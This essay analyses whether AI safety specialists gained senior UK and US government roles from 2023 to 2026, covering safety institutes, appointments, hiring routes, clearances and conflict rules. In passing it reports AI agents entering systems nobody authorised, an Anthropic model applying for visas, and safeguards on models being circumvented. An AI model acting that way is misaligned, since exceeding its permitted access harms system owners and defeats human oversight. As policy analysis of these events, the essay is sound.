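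Leung's promotion was to the highest post a safety specialist reached in either country in these years, and its timing is evidence against the idea that alarm produced it. Political interest in AI safety was low in 2025. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, illustrates the decline with two meetings in the same series. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, and by early 2025 the French version was an "AI Action Summit", where the American vice president, JD Vance, said he was not there to talk about AI safety. By the time Leung was promoted, ministers and officials had been able to watch her work for nearly two years.

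The prime minister had also designed the post of AI adviser for economic growth, not mainly for safety. Leung, a safety specialist, replaced Clifford, who had left for personal reasons (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Clifford's unpaid role was to help the AI industry grow and attract entrepreneurs (UK government, January 2025). The government asked Leung to help Britain "unlock the benefits" of AI and also to prepare for its effects (UK government, 2025, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*).

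### Elizabeth Kelly and Paul Christiano

The United States placed its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. In February 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as director. Kelly was a lawyer who had advised President Biden on economic policy at the White House and helped lead the work on his autumn 2023 executive order on AI, but she had never been a safety researcher.

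Two months later Raimondo made Christiano head of AI safety. He had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and had run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI before founding the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. His new job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, especially for abilities that might threaten national security. To take the job, he gave up his seat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Kelly had the job with more authority even though Christiano knew far more about the danger, much as we would expect if the rival argument were right.

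In March 2024, before Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment, the technology site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were "revolting" against it and that some employees and scientists had threatened to resign. They allegedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism (the view that we should do much more to protect future generations) would damage NIST's reputation for objectivity. An Ars Technica article, reproduced in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, calls the VentureBeat report controversial and attributes the claim to two anonymous sources.

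That is weak evidence of a revolt, because two people can truthfully say that their colleagues are angry without knowing whether five or fifty of them are. A week later, the Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described "a mutiny brewing", but it was repeating VentureBeat's story, so it adds no independent support. It seems safe to believe that somebody at NIST objected strongly, but not that most of the staff did.

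The objection rested partly on critics' claim that Christiano put the chance of AI "doom" at 50 percent. On a podcast in 2023, he had said that he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover that kills people, and that the overall chance of doom might approach 50-50 shortly after AI systems reach human level. Some scientists at a measurement agency would dislike either figure, because nobody can check it.

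Raimondo publicly responded that the people she had selected were "the best in their fields." The article that Slashdot reproduced also credited Christiano with experience of reducing AI risks. A Slashdot reader commented that nobody hires a security guard to assume that everything is fine. The best argument for Christiano was probably that the job involved measuring what a model can do, which is close to NIST's ordinary work. Someone with gloomy forecasts can still run a fair test, particularly if other people can repeat it.

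Hogarth had written something at least as alarming in a national newspaper two months before his appointment. Sunak shared his concern, and the Taskforce had no long-serving scientists who might see the new chair as a threat to their reputation. Raimondo evidently didn't mind Christiano's views either, since she appointed him. The opposition came from staff below her, which shows that a specialist can have the support of the person who appoints them and still join colleagues who don't want them.

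### What happened to the two institutes in 2025

At the start of 2025, TIME called Britain's AI Safety Institute the most advanced government program in the world for evaluating AI risks. The institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch, and had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, which worked out of moldy offices in Maryland and Colorado.

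Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on freedom of speech. It also announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticized the turn toward defense, arguing that advanced AI models introduce security weaknesses of their own.

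The name change did little harm to safety specialists. Irving and Leung stayed, and the government extended Hogarth's term as chair to December 2025. Research on losing control of AI continued, and the institute now also offers more than £15 million in research grants. The change most hurt researchers who studied bias and other social harms, who had never been as central to the organization.

The American institute had a much worse year. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. In February his administration sent no staff from the institute to the Paris summit, and Kelly left the same month, later joining Anthropic. Most of the institute's employees had been in their jobs for a year or less, so they were at risk when the administration began dismissing federal workers who were still on probation.

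In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would serve as the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing, assess foreign AI systems and help resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It would still test for what Lutnick's department called demonstrable risks. The department gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but did not mention loss of control, the risk Christiano was best known for studying.

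CAISI survived and continued some of its technical work. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. A model evaluator could still do useful work there, as long as the subject suited the administration. The budget remained around $10 million a year.

### Why Britain gave safety specialists more

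Sunak's personal interest is the most obvious explanation, and it explains a lot. He persuaded the companies to promise early access to their models, gave up a senior aide and publicly backed the project. Biden was interested too, but he left the institute to the Commerce Department. Sunak's interest explains less well why the British institute lasted, because it kept growing after he lost office in July 2024. Starmer's party had promised binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models, so he had no reason to dismantle it. Trump saw the American institute as part of his predecessor's agenda. If Starmer had seen the British institute that way, its specialists might have had a similar year.

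The second possible explanation, that Britain created a new body outside the old hierarchy, is only partly true. The Taskforce belonged to a government department, whose top official answered for its spending, and the Treasury's usual controls applied. But the department was only a few months old and had almost no AI researchers who could object to the newcomers. The Record reported that ministers had also disbanded the advisory board of an existing center for data ethics while Downing Street built the Taskforce. Christiano, by contrast, joined NIST, an agency with more than a century of established practice. The newness of the Taskforce and its department therefore helps explain why British specialists met less resistance from colleagues, although the resistance at NIST did not keep Christiano out.

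Pay can't account for the difference between the two countries. Staff at the British institute, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, according to The Star, and the main American federal pay scale had almost exactly the same maximum in 2025. Both figures are far below what AI companies pay, and many of the British researchers had turned down packages worth millions of dollars. The institute's salaries were high for British officials, which probably helped it recruit.

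Of the differences between the two countries, funding best explains why Britain had a chief scientist and a team of research directors while the American institute had one prominent safety researcher near the top. A British prime minister with a majority in Parliament can commit £100 million in April and have someone spending it by the summer. Biden could order the creation of an institute, but Congress decided its budget and allowed only about $10 million for the first year. An institute with ten times the money can hire far more researchers and needs several senior ones to lead them. Senate confirmation doesn't explain the difference at this level, because neither Kelly nor Christiano needed it.

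Britain may also have been more willing to give safety researchers these posts because the posts carried little power. Soon after Sunak announced that the companies had promised early access to their models, his officials asked for the model weights. The companies refused, and TIME reports that officials privately admitted it had been a mistake to ask. They concluded that staying friendly with the companies was more important than pressing them. An American institute with real authority could have delayed products from some of the country's most valuable companies, so the industry and its allies in Congress had more reason to care who ran it.

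Britain's response to ChatGPT satisfied the first four of the hopeful argument's five premises reasonably well. The government worried about controlling AI, brought in new people, favored safety expertise for much of the technical work and did so within months. The fifth premise, about authority, failed because Leung could advise officials under two prime ministers and Irving could direct research, but neither could stop a company from releasing a model. When Britain created its first cabinet-level post for AI in July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave it to Kanishka Narayan, a member of Parliament who had held a more junior technology job under Starmer, according to Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026).

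## Whom Washington turned to in 2026

Events in the United States between April and December 2026 came close to testing the hopeful argument that a warning shot would open senior government roles to AI safety specialists. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed bankers and intelligence officials, AI agents got into systems nobody had told them to enter, and President Trump set up a task force that reports directly to him. As far as public reporting shows, his administration chose only one AI safety specialist to run an office during those months, and he lost the job within days.

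### Collin Burns and CAISI

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns to lead CAISI. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he was the lead author of a 2023 OpenAI paper on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. He was clearly an AI safety specialist, and the job was technical. Anthropic had announced Mythos on April 7, but his selection may not have been a response to it. Choosing a federal official usually takes longer than two weeks, and the department may well have settled on him before it knew much about Mythos.

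International Business Times' *Another AI Leader In The Trump Admin Has Quit* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the White House pushed Burns out after four days. According to that report, some of the president's senior advisers had not been briefed on the appointment and were worried about his past closeness to an AI company. MeriTalk's summary of the Post's reporting says the White House removed him after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic.

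The Commerce Department gave a gentler account. An official told Mitchell (2026), who writes for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, that the department was grateful for Burns's willingness to serve but had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell's article, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still in onboarding when the department selected somebody else. The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026) repeated this in July.

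The accounts disagree mainly about whether Burns had started work, and even that may be a difference in wording, since a new employee can be both in the job and in onboarding during the first week. According to a note under Mitchell's article, an earlier version described Burns as leaving CAISI, which suggests that the site also first thought he had already started. The reason he lost the job is more important, and the department's account does not contradict the Post's explanation, because the department gave no reason and did not call him unqualified.

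Having worked at Anthropic was a particular disadvantage that spring. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the company had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or to watch Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for anything lawful. In February Trump announced that the government would stop doing business with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sought to declare it a supply chain risk. In March a federal judge blocked enforcement of Trump's directive.

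On April 17, less than a week before the news about Burns, a White House official said that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, would meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss Mythos. The White House was willing to hear from Amodei but would not let a former Anthropic researcher run a small testing office.

### Chris Fall and Arvind Raman

Chris Fall, a science administrator who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. In June, Fall held the technical meetings in Washington while the commerce secretary was abroad negotiating over Anthropic's newest models.

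He resigned in July after three months, and nobody gave a reason. He was the third AI testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The article also reports that officials were arguing at the time about whether to restrict Chinese AI models, but there is no evidence linking this to his departure.

Arvind Raman, who directs CAISI's parent agency, took over as CAISI's acting head. He is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NDTV. The Commerce Department said in July that it could name a permanent director within weeks. CAISI still had no permanent director in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

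In those months OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Australia revealed the Medicare breach, and an Anthropic model applied for American visas. If alarm about AI created a strong demand for safety specialists, one would expect to see it first in the top job at CAISI, because the post already existed, was vacant and needed no Senate vote. The department may have approached specialists who refused. After what happened to Burns, a researcher with a good job at a laboratory would have had reason to refuse.

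### Who gained influence after Mythos

David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, both from Silicon Valley, did the most to shape Trump's AI policy in the first year of his second term. Sacks left his White House post in March, and by June Krishnan was preparing to leave. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes who was taking their place.

Of the officials who started with little influence over AI policy, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a former hedge fund manager, gained the most. His department helps protect banks from hackers but had not been a leader on AI policy. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technology experts in federal offices. He and Vice President JD Vance also questioned AI executives about the security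 of their models.

In June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, became concerned that people could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that he called Bessent. Testing models was CAISI's job and had never been the Treasury's, but Jassy evidently wanted somebody who could get the president's attention.

Wiles, a political strategist, did not usually deal with AI policy. She listened to Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial system and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly been out of favor for straying from the administration's message in interviews. But his department controls exports, and he became central again when he signed the letter restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models. Within days he stood beside Trump at the G7 summit.

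Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had the title best suited to the problem but was struggling. His office reportedly led much of the drafting of the president's June order on AI, but it had only a few dozen staff, and his head of policy was about to leave. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

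Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, which advises the president on economic policy, was the least known of the five. He had worked with Sacks and Krishnan to persuade Congress to override state AI laws, and Axios describes him as carrying on their work inside the White House.

None of the five is an AI safety specialist. Each already held office when Mythos appeared, and those who rose fastest could offer the president something he needed immediately, such as the banks' confidence or the legal power to restrict a product over a weekend. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the technical talks in June included the National Security Agency (NSA), the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer, and that one source was surprised by how many agencies took part. The crisis did bring more people into AI work, but they were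 mainly officials from other parts of the government.

Horizon remarks that few observers would have predicted the Treasury's role six months earlier. Even experienced insiders could not easily have positioned themselves for it.

### The June 2 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It divides the work as follows.

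| Office | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Form a clearinghouse, with willing companies, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs | 30 days |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Issue binding instructions to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems | 30 days |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA together | Develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for early government access | 60 days |
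| Director of the NSA | Decide which models are powerful enough for the scheme to cover | None stated |
| Commerce Department, through CAISI's parent agency | Give its views on the classified test and the voluntary scheme | None of its own |

Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes compulsory licensing. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, compares the text with a draft that the White House had rejected in May. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some in the industry had wanted to cut to 14. It also left the commerce secretary out of the consultations, which would have excluded the department that had tested AI models since 2023 from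 the scheme.

The order doesn't mention CAISI or the possibility of people losing control of an AI system. The classified test measures how much a model can help someone hack a computer. The order's only instruction on hiring is for the federal personnel office to expand its recruitment of cybersecurity specialists. A government that defines the problem as cybersecurity has little need for alignment researchers, even if it respects them.

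A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. The center had published an evaluation of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as recently as May 1. Budd asked them to let the center continue its work and, as far as possible, publish its findings.

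The restriction also affects the careers of CAISI researchers, because published evaluations are one of the few ways for government scientists to become known outside their agency. If the results stay secret, only the officials who read them can be impressed by the researchers' work.

### The four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The one-page agreement had no penalties or timetable. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. Soon afterward Trump told Axios that he would name an AI czar within three or four days.

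The hopeful argument is about decision-making posts like AI czar. On October 4 Trump gave that job to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and named three other serving officials to lead the new Super Intelligence Force with him. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vance and Bessent would also belong to the force.

Clayton is a lawyer who spent much of his career advising companies at the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and was the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan in the second. He had been director of national intelligence for about two months when Trump gave him responsibility for AI as well.

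Andrew Ferguson is also a lawyer. He clerked for Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas, worked for Senate Republicans and argued Virginia's appeals as the state's solicitor general. He joined the Federal Trade Commission in 2024, and Trump made him its chairman in January 2025.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is best known for raising money and making deals for the ride-hailing company Uber. Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office, was for many years the managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI.

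Trump chose people he had already appointed to other posts. Michael and Kupor know the technology industry well, though from the business side. None of the four built a career in computer security either, so the choices don't simply show a preference for security experts over safety experts.

Clayton's background suits the accord. Internal controls, outside auditors and independent board committees are standard tools of American securities law, which his old agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), enforces. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, he may also allow the industry to set up its own regulatory body, and the SEC has long supervised such a body for stockbrokers. A former securities regulator was a sensible choice once the White House had decided that the task was to make companies keep promises about their own management,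 though he would have been a strange choice to find out why AI agents disobey instructions.

### The Force's powers and progress

Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that the Force has no budget or statutory authority. It therefore depends on the powers its members hold in their other jobs. Ferguson, for example, was already investigating two of the companies that had signed the accord. This helps explain why all the leaders were serving officials. An outside researcher would have brought knowledge but no powers, and the Force could not have granted any.

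The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period should therefore end in mid-February 2027. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, describes the result as a report on AI's risks and opportunities.

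The members divided up the work, with Clayton and Cairncross to run a group on the accord and Michael to build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. The force's first action had been its reporting demand over the visa applications a few days earlier, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

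The Force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside advisers. The study is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The last is the item on the Force's agenda closest to the central concern of AI safety researchers. The council's co-chair is David Sacks, who has publicly asked whether Anthropic frightens people as a tactic, although he thought its warning about Mythos was largely real. The council's members include the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They may well consult safety researchers about controlling models, but those researchers would then be advising a panel that is itself advisory.

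In December the Force obtained its first dated commitments. They include the deadlines for safety teams, auditors and minimum standards. Each of the six companies is also to aim to have an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review the company's compliance. Stan reports that Kratsios joined the Force's four leaders when they met the companies to agree on the dates.

That is reasonable progress for two months, given that the original accord had no timetable, but the commitments are still voluntary. They should create jobs for people who know how to test AI models, because six very large companies need internal teams and outside auditors within weeks. Those jobs will be at companies and auditors, not in government.

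### Experts who got closer to power

Some evidence from 2026 also supports the hopeful argument. In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited those two to help manage the center about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

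Working there would give technical staff regular contact with people who brief the president, and Jade Leung's career in Britain shows that such contact can lead to a senior role. But the arrangement leaves them under two insiders, and critics fear that it will make the center lose its independence. Nobody has publicly named the three officials, so they could be safety researchers or administrators who have spent their careers on technical standards.

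The government also called in experts who worked for the companies. After the June restrictions on its models, Anthropic was due to send three senior technical employees, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, to the Commerce Department. Graham leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, and Carlini is a well-known security researcher. Officials needed their expertise, but the three would be representing a company that wanted the restrictions lifted, which put them in a poor position to be offered government jobs.

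A national security memorandum that accompanied the June order is more promising. Horizon reports that it directs the personnel office, Kupor's agency, to create an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a pool of outside AI experts whom the government would vet in advance and call on when needed. If the reserve is ready before the next serious incident, safety specialists could be at work in days, which would largely resolve doubts about the hopeful argument's fourth premise, about timing. But they would be temporary helpers, and judging by the reserve's name, national security officials will decide what help is needed.

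Sacks shows how much influence an outsider can have when the president trusts him. After he left his White House post, he reportedly stepped in to delay an earlier version of the June order. No safety researcher outside the government is known to have had a comparable effect on the order.

### Should security agencies be in charge of AI?

The June order gave the most technical decision to an intelligence agency, the NSA, and there are good arguments for that choice. The NSA employs some of the government's best computer security experts and is responsible for protecting its classified networks. It knows a great deal about foreign hackers' plans that a civilian laboratory would struggle to find out. It can also keep its findings secret, which matters because a detailed report on which systems a new model can break into would help anyone who wanted to break into them. And the NSA already had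 an AI Security Center, which had been working with CAISI on evaluations.

OpenAI and other companies wanted a civilian agency to do the testing. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and did not object to its involvement, but he argued that the leading laboratories had come to trust the civilian center and that the center's published findings helped researchers everywhere. The center's reports on DeepSeek had also warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models, which a secret report could not have done. Because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, a company might also reasonably worry that the agency would prefer to keep secret some of the software flaws that a model finds.

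CISA, the other security agency in the scheme, has a capacity problem. According to Horizon, the agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

Washington chose these agencies partly because Mythos was a hacking tool. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects a similar shock in biology before long. Many people doubt this, but if it happened, the government would need different offices, and a test of hacking ability would not have revealed the danger in advance.

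The case for having the NSA measure how well a model can hack seems obvious, since a small civilian center cannot match the agency's staff or intelligence. The case is much weaker for loss of control, which concerns what a model does when nobody has asked it to do anything harmful. The answer is seldom a state secret, and researchers make progress by comparing cases across companies, as METR did with its public analysis of the Hugging Face attack. Budd's proposal to use both agencies would have kept such comparisons possible, but by November the administration had moved the center further under the White House, and the center was still not publishing.

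### How much was particular to this administration?

The two summaries of the Washington Post's story about Burns differ on what the advisers objected to. According to one, it was his closeness to an AI company, an objection that would apply to a large share of AI safety specialists under any president. According to the other, the advisers objected to Anthropic, which would mostly be a problem in 2026.

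The second reading is more likely. The same administration later made Kupor, whose old firm invests heavily in AI, one of the leaders of its task force. Its quarrel with Anthropic was also partly personal. One source told Axios that the company and the administration seemed to "speak in different languages", and officials were annoyed when Anthropic enlisted a cybersecurity expert they considered a radical Democrat. Since Anthropic employs so many of the field's researchers, the quarrel probably ruled out many candidates besides Burns, though another president might welcome them.

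The rapid turnover at CAISI and the feud between Bessent and Cairncross may also be more typical of this White House than of governments in general. But giving a new problem to trusted officials is much more common. President Biden's commerce secretary put a White House economic adviser in charge of the same center when Paul Christiano was available to lead it, and Britain gave its first cabinet post for AI to a serving politician. Australia's first response to the Medicare breach was for the prime minister to take up the complaint himself.

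A more serious incident might still produce different appointments. The incidents of 2026 killed nobody, so the year was a fairly weak test of the hopeful argument that a warning shot would bring safety specialists into senior roles. Without the quarrel over Anthropic, Burns, a safety specialist, might well have kept his job and been running the government's testing center when the Hugging Face attack came to light. It seems much less likely that he would then have been given Clayton's job in October.

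## Posts, hiring routes, clearances and conflicts of interest

No law stopped President Trump from making an AI safety researcher his AI czar in October 2026. A president can give White House jobs to almost anyone, and the czar job needed no Senate vote. Legal rules matter more for posts with their own powers, such as department head. They also affect how soon a newcomer can start work, see classified evidence and take part in decisions about a former employer.

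### Senate confirmation and acting officials

Under the Constitution, the president nominates the most senior officials and the Senate votes on them. Congress can let the president or a department head appoint lower-ranking officials without a Senate vote. Roughly 1,300 posts need a Senate vote, including the cabinet secretaries, the director of national intelligence, the National Cyber Director, and the heads of the White House science office and of CAISI's parent agency. The president alone chooses the chief of staff, the national security adviser and most other White House staff. The commerce secretary can pick the director of CAISI without a Senate vote, so Collin Burns could get and lose that job within days.

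Confirmation routinely takes months. Chris Inglis waited about two months to be confirmed as National Cyber Director, even though hardly anyone opposed him. In 2025 the Republican majority changed the Senate's rules so that it can approve large groups of lower-level nominees in a single vote, but cabinet nominees still need separate votes. Democrats will control the Senate from January 2027, so a nominee will need support from both parties.

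In the meantime, an acting official can do the job. Suppose the National Cyber Director resigned the day after an AI agent shut down a power grid. Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, the director's top deputy would normally take over. The president could instead choose someone already confirmed by the Senate for another post, or a senior employee who had worked in the same office for at least 90 days of the previous year. A safety researcher at a university or laboratory fits none of these categories. An acting official can usually serve for 210 days, and longer while a nomination is pending.

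Presidents have tried to get around this. In 2019 the Trump administration wanted Ken Cuccinelli, an outsider, to run the immigration services agency. It created a new deputy post for him, designated it the agency's top deputy position, and made him acting director the same day. A federal judge ruled the appointment unlawful the following year. A president can also fill a post while the Senate is in recess, but the Senate now holds brief sessions during most of its breaks to prevent this. In 2014 the Supreme Court struck down three of President Obama's recess appointments because the break had been too short.

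Lawyers generally read the 1998 act as covering only posts that somebody has already held, so a new Senate-confirmed post may stay empty unless Congress names a temporary holder. When Congress created the consumer bureau that Elizabeth Warren had proposed, it gave some of the bureau's powers to the Treasury secretary until the Senate confirmed a director.

These rules favor insiders for reasons unrelated to trust. A president who wants someone with legal powers in charge by the next morning can only choose people who already hold those powers. The appointment of Jay Clayton and three other serving officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority of its own, is therefore weaker evidence for the rival argument than it first appears.

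### The faster hiring routes

Agencies have several ways to bring outsiders into posts below the top level without an open competition. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams et al., November 2025), a report from the Institute for Law & AI and two other research groups, compares these routes in detail and examines which would work in an AI emergency. It concludes that the government has too few AI security specialists of its own and could not bring in others quickly enough. The times in the table assume that nobody has prepared in advance.

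| Route | Who is eligible | Work allowed | Time to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers, after 90 days with that employer | Almost any, including leading a project, but not supervising federal staff | 3 to 6 months, sometimes a year |
| Expert or consultant | Anyone, whoever employs them | Specialist work that the agency's regular staff do not do; no supervising and no final decisions on policy | Potentially quick, but legal review can cause delays |
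| Schedule A | Varies by category; the broadest covers any critical hiring need | Broad, and can overlap with regular staff's work | Weeks or months; perhaps days for a critical need |
| Special government employee | Someone the agency expects to work no more than 130 days a year | Depends on how the agency hired the person | None of its own, since this is a status and not a hiring route |
| Contractor | Companies, universities and research centers, with their employees | Advice and technical work; no decisions on the government's behalf and no directing of federal staff | Weeks to 2 months under an existing contract; several months or more for a new one |

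An IPA assignment is in effect a loan of a researcher, who stays on the home institution's payroll. The two sides negotiate who bears the cost, so the government may pay nothing. An assignment lasts up to two years and can be extended once, by up to two more. The route would suit people at METR or Redwood Research, which are both nonprofits. But companies cannot lend staff this way, even public benefit corporations like Anthropic, and independent researchers cannot use the route either. The lender can also end the loan at any time. A university might agree to release an AI expert in a quiet year but refuse during a crisis, when its own systems were at risk.

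Agencies can hire experts and consultants from anywhere, including the laboratories. These hires can be paid at most about $163,000 a year, but they can waive that pay and keep drawing a company salary. The bigger obstacle is that they must not do work the agency's regular staff already do, or fill in during a staff shortage. CAISI's staff already evaluate models, so CAISI might find it harder to hire a model evaluator this way than an agency that has none. Agencies also have little practice with this route. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission had only nine unpaid experts and consultants, and its inspector general found that it had no documented process for recruiting them.

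Schedule A is a list of job categories that agencies can fill without the usual examinations. Its category for critical hiring needs is probably the fastest route, but it allows only 30 days of service, which can be extended once by another 30. University faculty can serve up to 130 working days a year under a separate category. The federal personnel office can add new categories without asking Congress. Scott Kupor, who runs that office, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so the Force could have a category written for AI emergencies.

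Contracting works best when the paperwork is done in advance. The government can sign an open-ended contract with several suppliers and order particular services later. It can also skip full competition when it has an unusually urgent need. RAND and MITRE, two research organizations with long-standing government sponsorship, already have many staff with security clearances. However, an agency must keep enough expertise of its own to judge what contractors tell it. Otherwise the contractors make the decisions in practice, which the rules forbid.

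These routes lead mainly to technical and advisory work. People on loan cannot supervise federal staff, consultants cannot decide policy, Schedule A excludes policy-determining posts, and contractors cannot make discretionary decisions for the government. Special government employees, however, can hold powerful White House jobs, as David Sacks did.

### Security clearances

A clearance is official permission to see classified information, given after a background investigation. The two levels most relevant to an AI emergency are Secret, for information whose release could seriously damage national security, and Top Secret, where the damage could be exceptionally grave. Access to some intelligence also requires approval for "sensitive compartmented information", which agencies restrict to named groups of people.

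A Secret clearance typically takes several months, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Top Secret with access to compartmented information takes at least six months, and often a year or more. Investigators interview the candidate, relatives, friends, neighbors and past employers, and there are too few investigators. Even someone with a current clearance can wait weeks or months for a new agency to accept it. Cost is a smaller obstacle than delay, starting at a little over $5,000 for a first Top Secret clearance.

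An interim clearance lets a candidate start after an initial review of the paperwork, which can save several months. Agencies differ in how readily they grant one, and some restrict the work so heavily that the person can do little useful work.

Only US citizens can hold a clearance. Non-citizens can sometimes get limited access to particular information, but not enough to attend most classified meetings. The citizenship rule excludes much of the field. In 2022, non-citizens earned 59 percent of the AI-related doctorates from American universities. Non-citizens also face restrictions on federal employment, although one Schedule A category permits hiring them when no qualified citizen is available.

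Past drug use is another obstacle, particularly for people from Silicon Valley, where attitudes toward it are relaxed. Clearance officials apply federal standards, even though most states have legalized marijuana in some form and a few have legalized certain psychedelics. Some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others disregard use from several years ago. An agency can make an exception for someone it badly needs, but this takes more time and follows no consistent rule. Lying on the form is a crime and usually hurts an application more than the drug use would have.

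These delays are shorter for people the president wants. On the first day of his second term, Trump ordered interim Top Secret clearances, valid for up to six months, for White House staff whose background checks were not finished. He could do the same for a safety researcher. Clayton's office also sets the standards that all agencies use to judge applicants. Together, Clayton and Kupor could remove much of the delay in clearance and hiring without a new law.

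### Shares in AI companies

Federal criminal law bars officials from taking a substantial part in any "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or outside employer. A particular matter concerns specific parties or a well-defined group. Examples include an investigation of one laboratory and a safety rule for the few companies that build the largest models. A national plan for science education would be too broad to count.

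Conflict-of-interest rules are a serious problem for laboratory staff because they receive much of their pay as shares, options or promises of future shares. The conflict begins when the company grants the shares, even if the employee cannot sell them for years. The rules exempt small holdings, usually up to $15,000 in a publicly traded company, but a senior researcher at a leading laboratory is likely to own far more.

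The researcher can sell the shares, stay out of every matter that affects the company, or ask for a waiver. Selling is unattractive for a job that may last only a few weeks. Staying out would exclude the researcher from the investigation where their knowledge of the company's models would be most useful. The agency has to justify each waiver on the facts of the case, so officials cannot count on getting one quickly.

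Special government employees face somewhat lighter rules. Unlike regular staff, they can keep their outside salary while the government also pays them, and their company can release promised shares early for them to sell. But the criminal ban on working on matters that affect their own finances still applies in full. They also cannot defer tax on investments they have to sell, as regular officials can, so selling may cost them more. After leaving, they may never represent anyone before the government on a specific case in which they took a substantial part. MIT advises its staff that they may have to avoid any involvement in the same matter when they return.

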